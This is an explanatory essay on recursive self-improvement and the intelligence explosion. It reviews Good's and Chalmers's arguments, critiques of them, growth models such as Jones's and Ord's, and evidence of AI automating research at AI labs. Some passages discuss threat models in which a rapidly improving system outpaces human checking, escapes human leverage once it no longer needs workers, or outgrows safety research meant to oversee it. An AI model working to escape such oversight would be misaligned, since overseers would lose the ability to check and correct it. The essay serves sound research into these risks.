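# Self-improving AI: whether its intelligence would grow without limit, and what a finite superintelligence would still need from people

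## What self-improvement means and the four questions it raises

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. If each improvement speeds up the next, AI progress could accelerate sharply, in what is usually called an intelligence explosion. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether one is coming, how far it would go and how much it would leave for people to do. The question has become more practical now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

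The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and the resulting explosion in intelligence would leave humans far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many retellings drop this proviso, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in a 1993 essay on the "Singularity".

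Good's passage describes a loop in which one machine designs a second that is better at everything, including design, so the second is better placed to design a third. He doesn't say there how long each turn of the loop takes (the generation time) or how much each turn gains. If every machine improves on its predecessor by 10%, ability compounds like money at a fixed rate of interest. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever 22% better than the first. Later writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, turned Good's few sentences into arguments with explicit premises.

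### Where AI already takes part in building AI

A current model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, developers have the network predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and code. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make later guesses a little better. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use.

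In post-training, developers adjust the numbers again, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If an automatic check scores the attempts, for example by running software tests or checking a proof, the score is called a verifiable reward. Engineers then add a harness, which consists of the tools, memory and control code that let the model work through long tasks as an agent.

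Alongside this work, researchers run experiments, many of them on small models, to find out which changes to include in the next big training run. Evaluators also test what the finished model can do. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had ten business days before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

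AI's share of the work is largest in engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, and an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines, and Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Models also supply material for post-training. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate their own reasoning problems, check the answers by running code, and learn from the results.

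On experiments with a fixed goal, Claude is already well ahead of people. Anthropic gives each new model the same chore, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, where a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4. (Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much slack the starting code has.)

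Choosing what to try next is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked various models what they would do instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that does better mainly where the researcher went wrong can offer a good second opinion, but it isn't ready to direct research yet.

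Models look even weaker at designing evaluations. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This unevenness matters for Good's loop because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing the next improvement. Doubling a model's speed at fixing websites contributes to the loop only if the gain carries over to choosing, running and judging changes to AI.

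### Software, chip designs and chip production

The feedback can run through software alone. If AI finds a training method that needs half the computation, the same chips can train a stronger model, which can then search for the next method. This loop needs no new factory, so it could run faster than any loop that does. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces one name for the extreme case, a "software-only singularity", to the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett.

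AI can also design chips that do more computation for the same money and electricity. But a factory has to make the chips before they are useful, and getting a new chip from initial design to volume production usually takes years.

AI could also improve itself by increasing the number of chips it runs on. AI products earn money that buys more chips, and more chips make better AI. Further off, AI-run robots might build and staff the chip factories themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include the revenue loop in their models and regard it as plainly under way inside individual AI firms. They still focus their calculations on software, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A forecast that AI progress could explode "without new hardware" therefore rests on different evidence from a forecast that it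 could explode once robots build chip plants.

### Units for the inputs and the output

"Compute" means computation, and AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute builds the final model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Experimental compute tests research ideas, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it accounted for about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Inference compute runs finished models, including the agents that write code for researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to this internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. All three uses can draw on the same chips, so a chip running an AI researcher is unavailable for testing that researcher's ideas.

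Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a given capability requires, and it doubles when the same result takes half as much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training a model to GPT-2's level took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. Researchers often multiply efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", so a company that triples both in a year has nine times as much effective compute.

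To say how strongly one quantity drives another, economists use elasticity: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers yields 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the staff raises discoveries by only about 41%. Elasticities multiply along a chain, which makes them convenient for loops. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises research output by 0.3%. Going once around the loop then turns a 1% gain into a 0.6% gain. (These are invented numbers; the real ones are hard to measure.)

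Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have built substitutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so it would complete about half the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself took. METR updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models have a horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is clearest on work that a computer can check, and it is much weaker evidence about work that calls for judgment.

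The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. By Epoch AI's figures, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The scale has no maximum score, but this isn't evidence that intelligence has no maximum.

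### One term, several meanings

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things, which two researchers at METR sorted in a short note. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Clark has since called this autonomous version "maximalist" and distinguished it from a "prosaic" version in which AI companies' productivity compounds.

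Cunningham and colleagues list similar usages and object that the loosest covers almost every technology in history, since even a blacksmith who forges a better hammer has improved the means of making hammers. They also warn against equating full automation with acceleration. If new ideas get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve, progress will slow even in a fully automated laboratory. Their own test is self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress speeds up even though no outside input, such as staff or computing power, is growing.

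From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which help to make better ones still, with or without people in the loop. A narrower definition would assume in advance how strong the feedback is and how much of the work is automated, which are open questions. "Intelligence explosion" here means a period of sharp acceleration, whatever comes afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but many people who expect an explosion don't expect anything infinite.

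### Fast, unbounded, superhuman, independent

Self-improving AI raises four questions: whether progress would be fast, whether it would be unbounded, whether it would end far above human level, and whether the resulting system would still need people. People who argue about self-improving AI tend to answer one of these questions and then treat the other three as settled.

Speed is the easiest of these to measure, provided we specify what is changing. AI could improve very quickly at optimising algorithms while the wider economy barely changes. There is already some evidence of acceleration. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

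How fast something grows doesn't determine whether its growth has a limit. Bacteria in a dish can double every twenty minutes, but they stop when the food runs out. A quantity that doubles every year for ever is unbounded, but it is still finite on any given date. Singular growth would pass every finite level before a fixed date. A ceiling, by contrast, is a level of capability that a system approaches but cannot pass.

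The third question is how any limit on the system's intelligence compares with human ability, since the limit could fall anywhere. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and its intelligence can still be finite. Doing a large volume of work does not make a system superintelligent, because a thousand copies of a competent researcher may still miss what one much better researcher would find.

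Dependence on people comes in degrees. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR whose milestones Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people, and "supremacy" for the point at which removing people would raise productivity. Between those points, a system could survive without people but would do better with them.

Suppose an AI company automates its research. Within a year, the system produces a thousand times as much research as the company's former human staff did, which takes ten doublings of about five weeks each. It also solves problems that had defeated the best human teams. Then the easy discoveries run out, the chips are fully used, and progress levels off. The system can describe a better chip factory in complete detail but cannot build one without construction crews, equipment makers and power companies. In this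 case, progress is fast and ends far above human level, but it is bounded and the system still needs people. Progress could instead be slow, taking fifty years, and end in machines that mine, build and repair everything they use.

How much danger such a system poses depends heavily on how fast it improves and how much it needs people, because those determine how much time people have to react and whether they keep any leverage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons and new routes to autocracy. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place and could open a wide gap in power between whoever holds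 the best system and everyone else. As long as a system depends on human workers for its chips and electricity, those workers, their employers and their governments have some means of slowing it or setting terms, but they lose it once machines can do the same jobs. The danger depends little on whether growth is unlimited. The system in the example above stopped growing after a year, and by then it was already far beyond anyone's ability to check its work unaided.

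## The argument for an explosion and the premises in dispute

Good's reasoning is so short that it is hard to see where someone who disagrees should object. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

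1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to build the next system.

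Most resistance to Premise 1 came from philosophers who thought no machine could match the human mind. Chalmers answered that the brain is a physical mechanism that engineers could eventually copy, and that evolution produced it without foresight. He thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2040, a forecast that now looks cautious.

For premise 2 he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Machine learning is probably one, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent babies.

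Premise 3 rests on an induction over generations. Let AI₀ be the makers of the first AI+, AI₁ the AI+ itself, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. A later system counts as the next in the series only if its predecessor built it and it is at least δ more intelligent than that predecessor. If every AIₙ builds an AIₙ₊₁, intelligence rises by at least δ each generation and eventually reaches the level of AI++.

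But why would every AIₙ be able to build the next one? Chalmers's answer is the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If that system is also a 10% better designer, it can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. (In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system x could build. If a is more intelligent than b, then G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b).)

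### Superintelligence without infinity

The argument does not require infinite intelligence. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, one of Chalmers's illustrations, then gains of 10% each generation would reach it after 49. The conclusion would still be true if the proportionality thesis failed at the fiftieth. The thesis also needs to hold for only one kind of system, not for every possible mind.

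Chalmers gets to infinity by adding a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. In a speed explosion, each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before. If the first redesign takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many redesigns fit into four years. Chalmers says the known laws of physics rule this out, so he uses "singularity" for the explosion in intelligence alone, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

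### Measuring intelligence on one scale

The premises assume that intelligence is a single, measurable quantity. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) likewise notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line when we plot its logarithm. For example, much the same AI progress looks linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential in METR's time horizons.

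The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point with transistor counts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the fullest recent critique. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which hardly anyone believes.

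Chalmers's best answer is to drop general intelligence. The argument needs only an ability G that amplifies itself and an ability H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be programming, if better programmers can build systems that program better still, and H might be scientific reasoning. Whether H rises with G is a separate factual question for each ability, and Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This removes the need for a single scale of intelligence, but "proportionate" still depends on how we score G. The proportionality thesis is neither true nor false until someone defines the units, for example by specifying what counts as a 10% improvement in programming.

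### Gains that shrink

Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would lead to runaway growth in intelligence, partly because AI methods tend to improve quickly at first and then stall. He also points out that a system could keep improving itself forever without its intelligence, measured on an agreed scale, ever passing a fixed limit. This happens in Good's loop if each gain is half the previous one.

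The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same objection to Chalmers. In a later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a case, since each system in the series must beat the last by at least δ. That is correct, but the objection then applies to whether the series continues. If gains shrink, at some point no system qualifies as the next in the series.

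Suppose a system's first redesign raises its intelligence by 10%, the next by 9%, the next by 8.1%, and so on, with each gain nine-tenths of the one before. Starting from 1, its intelligence rises to 1.1, then 1.199, then about 1.296, and levels off at about 2.65. The proportionality thesis fails narrowly at the first step. AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, but the best system it can build (1.199) is only 9% better than the best they could build (1.1). A similar shortfall recurs in every generation, which is why intelligence levels off instead of growing without limit.

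Small changes to the pattern matter enormously:

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Generations to reach 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 49 | none |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%… (each 1% smaller than the last) | 2.49 | 65 | about 17,300 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%… (each 10% smaller than the last) | 1.88 | never | about 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ | none |

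The bottom row is based on *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017). Yampolskiy points out that diminishing returns don't guarantee a ceiling, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number even though its terms shrink towards zero. He is right, but growth this slow would be useless. Even at one generation a second, reaching 100 would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe. The system in the second row has a ceiling, but it reaches 100 only 16 generations later than the system whose gains never shrink. We could therefore know whether growth is bounded and still know very little about how far above human level AI would get.

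Thorstad gives several reasons to expect gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first whether the angler is a person or an AI. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had earlier described a "complexity brake", meaning that each further advance takes more specialised knowledge as science goes deeper. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster.

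He adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles. The effect depends on the size of the decline. In the second row, each gain is 1% smaller than the last, and the system still reaches more than 17,000 times its starting level. Most people on both sides accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether the difficulty grows faster than the researchers improve.

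Thorstad's evidence from performance tests is weaker than it looks. He cites findings by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But chess ratings are logarithmic, because a lead of a given number of points means the same odds of winning at any level. A program that gains points steadily is multiplying its odds against an unchanged opponent, so whether its progress is slow or fast again depends on whether we measure it in points or odds.

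### Better thinkers and better designers

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing. Chalmers holds that Turing's design ability was only modestly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, whereas Thorstad supposes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

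A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks illustrated the gap with a parody. If we trained a "superteacher", better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would accept this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if Good's is more convincing, the reason must be something particular to machines and their design.

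Walsh argues that being intelligent at a task isn't the same as being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and he regards this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that better speech recognition had done nothing for deep learning. That example is less convincing now that models speed up the code that trains other models. The distinction still has some support, because the same models are much weaker at deciding what to research. Yampolskiy, who also calls this objection probably the strongest, replies that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. His reply doesn't establish the proportionality thesis, because a system could be a better designer than any person and still gain less with each redesign.

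John Storrs Hall (2007) pointed out a more basic problem in *Self-improving AI*: even if people built a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, and it could do the same, it would not follow that either could build something better, let alone keep doing so forever. Hall uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. The early AI programs AM and Eurisko also seemed to learn well for a while, then stalled.

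Hall still concludes that universality is possible, and his best evidence is the scientific community. Individual scientists get set in their ways and eventually die, but science as a whole has repeatedly discarded its old frameworks and has no obvious limit to what it can learn. He suspects that the average person falls just short of universality. On this view, a takeoff would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would come more slowly than people had feared.

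The need for a community slows software less than it slows people, because a company with one AI research scientist can make thousands of copies. The copies would share the same blind spots, though, which matters if progress depends on mavericks, as Hall thinks it often does. The example of science also supports less than he concludes from it, because scientists have accumulated knowledge without any visible limit, but with roughly the same brains throughout.

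### Reinvestment and the evidence from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from that last fact. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except their own brains. An AI could use its discoveries to build larger, faster or better-designed versions of itself. Yudkowsky therefore treats the explosion as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more cognitive work a system gets back when it puts cognitive work into improving cognition.

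He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to k neutrons, on average, in the next round of fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not been released with a delay. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as how much each one gains.

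Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns on intelligence are high. If each improvement in the brain had required ten times as much evolution as the last, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.8 million.

Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, yet it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra thinking had brought little advantage, a more efficient brain should have shrunk, doing the same work on less food. Better mental "software" must therefore have made additional "hardware" more worthwhile.

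Natural selection achieved this without foresight and without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky infers that a system whose own intelligence drives the improvement would make the same kind of progress at an accelerating rate. He thinks this progress can continue beyond the human level, because human brains are badly designed for much of what people now do with them. Better software alone can also produce large gains. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 used about a fifth of the computing power of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but was rated about 500 points higher.

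He acknowledges that selection on the brain probably intensified as our ancestors came to compete more with their wits, so steady progress could hide falling returns. He replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 770 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and mutations with much smaller advantages usually vanish by chance. The improvements that did spread must therefore have given a meaningful advantage.

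The best reply is that they increased the number of offspring, which doesn't mean they greatly improved thinking. Someone slightly cleverer than their rivals might leave many more children, particularly if everyone prefers clever mates, and Yudkowsky admits that this would inflate the apparent returns. The evidence also stops at human level, so Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies here too, since returns measured up to that level may diminish above it.

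The record of research, where the difficulty of finding new ideas should show up, is also much less encouraging. Yudkowsky notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. His explanation is that large research communities dilute each person's contribution, a problem AI might avoid. But if the problems themselves are getting harder, AI will face the same difficulty. His evidence does make it unlikely that intelligence suddenly becomes hard to improve just above our own level. That is enough to expect machines cleverer than people, but it doesn't establish the proportionality thesis over 49 generations.

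### One system or a whole economy

Yudkowsky imagined a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else. He and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008 and again in a debate in 2011. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thinks progress comes from a whole economy of people and firms, to which any one AI would add very little. Hanson modeled the future as a society of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, which would let firms add skilled workers as easily as they add computers.

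Hanson counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that after the next jump the world economy would double in between a week and a month, compared with about 15 years now. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what kind of evidence to trust. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extrapolate from past transitions. Yudkowsky answered that the old growth curves all came from human brains, so there was no reason to expect them to continue once something else was doing the thinking. He also complained that everyone who extrapolates picks a different precedent, with Hanson choosing farming and industry and the inventor Ray Kurzweil choosing the steady improvement of computer chips.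 He thought a model built on copying human minds leaves out the most important possibility, better minds, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible.

Hanson's view is compatible with all of Chalmers's premises, because the "system" that improves from one generation to the next could be an entire economy. His view matters more for who ends up in control, since a lone project could get far ahead of everyone else, which wouldn't happen if the whole economy improved together. So far, competing companies that buy their chips from other companies have driven the improvement, which is closer to what Hanson describes. That could change if one company's AI came to do nearly all of its own research.

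### What reasoning can settle and what needs measurement

Much of this dispute is conceptual, so careful thinking can settle it. Chalmers's induction is valid. Reaching superintelligence takes a finite number of generations, so objections to infinite intelligence don't apply to it. Whether shrinking gains lead to a ceiling depends on how quickly they shrink. The scale for measuring intelligence is a convention, but we have to choose one before "proportionate" means anything.

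The remaining questions are at least partly factual. Some evidence already supports premise 2, since AI systems are helping to extend the methods that produced them. Researchers can test whether better programming brings better scientific judgement. Hall's question is partly mathematical, because a proof could in principle rule out unlimited learning, but whether any actual system has crossed the threshold is a factual question.

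The proportionality thesis is also factual, and it is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to give designers of different ability the same chips and the same time, then compare what they built. Even then, the early results would be inconclusive. After three generations, a system that gains 10% each time has reached 1.33, and one that will stall at 2.65 has reached 1.30, a difference that benchmark noise would easily hide. By the twentieth generation the difference is obvious, at 6.7 and 2.3, but it would be too late to serve as a warning.

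## When improvement that feeds on itself explodes, compounds or slows

The proportionality thesis concerns how much each generation of machines gains on the last. To work out when anything would happen, we need an equation with time in it, and most models of self-improving AI start from this one:

dA/dt = kA^p

A measures the system's ability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how much faster A rises when A is larger. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the speed, and if p is 0.5, doubling A raises the speed by only about 41%.

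Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. With p = 2, A reaches 2 after six months, 4 after another three months and 8 about six weeks after that. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one year. With p = 1, every doubling takes about eight months, which is exponential growth. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so A keeps growing forever but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

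| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | A after ten years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% longer | 11 | never |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 36 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.7% longer | about 13,800 | never |
| 1 | the same | about 22,000 | never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | about 37,600 | in year 100 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | infinite | in year 10 |
| 2 | 50% shorter | infinite | in year 1 |

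After ten years, the three middle rows are still within a factor of three of one another, yet one of them is heading for infinity and the other two aren't. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a neat formula for such cases. If the exponent is 1 + 1/n, A reaches infinity at time n, so an exponent only slightly above 1 puts the date very far off. (Moravec adds that he was surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity.)

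The equation doesn't have to hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a standard comparison argument to show that if A always rises at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than it would under the equation. If A never rises faster than kA, it can't reach infinity in finite time.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that any researcher in the field takes the infinity literally. In physics, an infinity in a model usually means that something the model left out must take over before the infinity is reached. A hyperbola could still best describe AI progress over a huge range of ability.

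### AI as the research workforce

Recent models get their value of p from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". The power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

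Now let AI do the research. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers and A is their algorithmic efficiency, then doubling either one doubles the workforce, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant, like k, and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1.

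Doubling the research staff speeds up growth, but ideas get harder to find as A rises, and growth falls back to its old rate once A has doubled λ/β more times. When the researchers are AI, every doubling of A also doubles the staff. If λ/β is 1.5, each doubling of A adds enough staff to offset the extra difficulty of the next one and a half doublings, so growth never falls back. If λ/β is 0.5, the added staff offset the extra difficulty of only half the next doubling, and growth slows.

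The letter r has different meanings in the papers. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here, while Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use it for λ/β. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. With the values that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, they are also almost equal, since p is 1.39 and λ/β is 1.386. But if λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, λ/β would be 1.4 and p would be only 1.2. Each doubling would then take 13% less time than the last. Mistaking λ/β for p would give 24%.

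A λ of 1.40 is odd on Jones's reading, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) gave a reason to expect this of machines. He thought two experts were worth more "in the same head" than in the same room, because human scientists can share only what they can put into words, whereas the parts of one large machine can share everything. This argument supports building a bigger mind more than running a thousand separate copies of the same one, which may well duplicate each other's work.

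Most of the other quantities in the equation affect only when growth becomes infinite. In Li and colleagues' illustration, permanently moving half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, makes the time to infinity about 2.6 times as long but doesn't remove the asymptote. To turn singular growth into exponential growth, the diverted share has to keep rising with A, reaching 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level. Li and colleagues point out that even then, safety research might not keep pace with the systems it is meant to oversee.

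The threshold compares two rates, so it doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence, a point *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also makes. A fairly modest system could set off self-sustaining acceleration in a field where ideas were still easy to find, while a brilliant one might not if its field were nearly exhausted.

Some of the model's simplifying assumptions matter a great deal. It measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer. The model also treats C as fixed, leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and assumes that λ and β never change. Cunningham and colleagues expect λ and β to change as some input runs short, in which case growth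 could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

More elaborate models keep the same basic condition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds other research sectors and lets economic output fund more research. Growth is explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

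### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord asks whether this is true of feedback in general and finds that the asymptote results from this particular formula.

He replaces kA^p with any positive function f(A). When A is rising at speed f(A), a small further gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to go from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). If that time is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, A never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

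A growth rate of A log A falls between the two familiar cases. It outgrows any fixed multiple of A, so A grows faster than every exponential, but the integral of its reciprocal is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, the doubling from 2 to 4 takes about eight months, the next takes five and the next three and a half. The nth doubling eventually takes roughly 1/n of a year. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, as is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The first hundred doublings take 4.6 years and the first million take 13.8. After ten years A is still finite but has more than 6,600 digits.

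Ord suggests that AI research could behave like this if each researcher benefits slightly from everyone else's work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. If there are A researchers, their total output is then proportional to A log A. He later found that Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same formula for the same reason. Kurzweil did more than almost anyone to popularise the word "singularity", but he preferred this version because it has no asymptote. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

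The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in this kind of equation. Replacing A log A with A(log A)² brings the asymptote back, and a little fishing out would reduce growth to exponential or below. Ord admits that A log A would be a curiosity if continuous equations were all that mattered.
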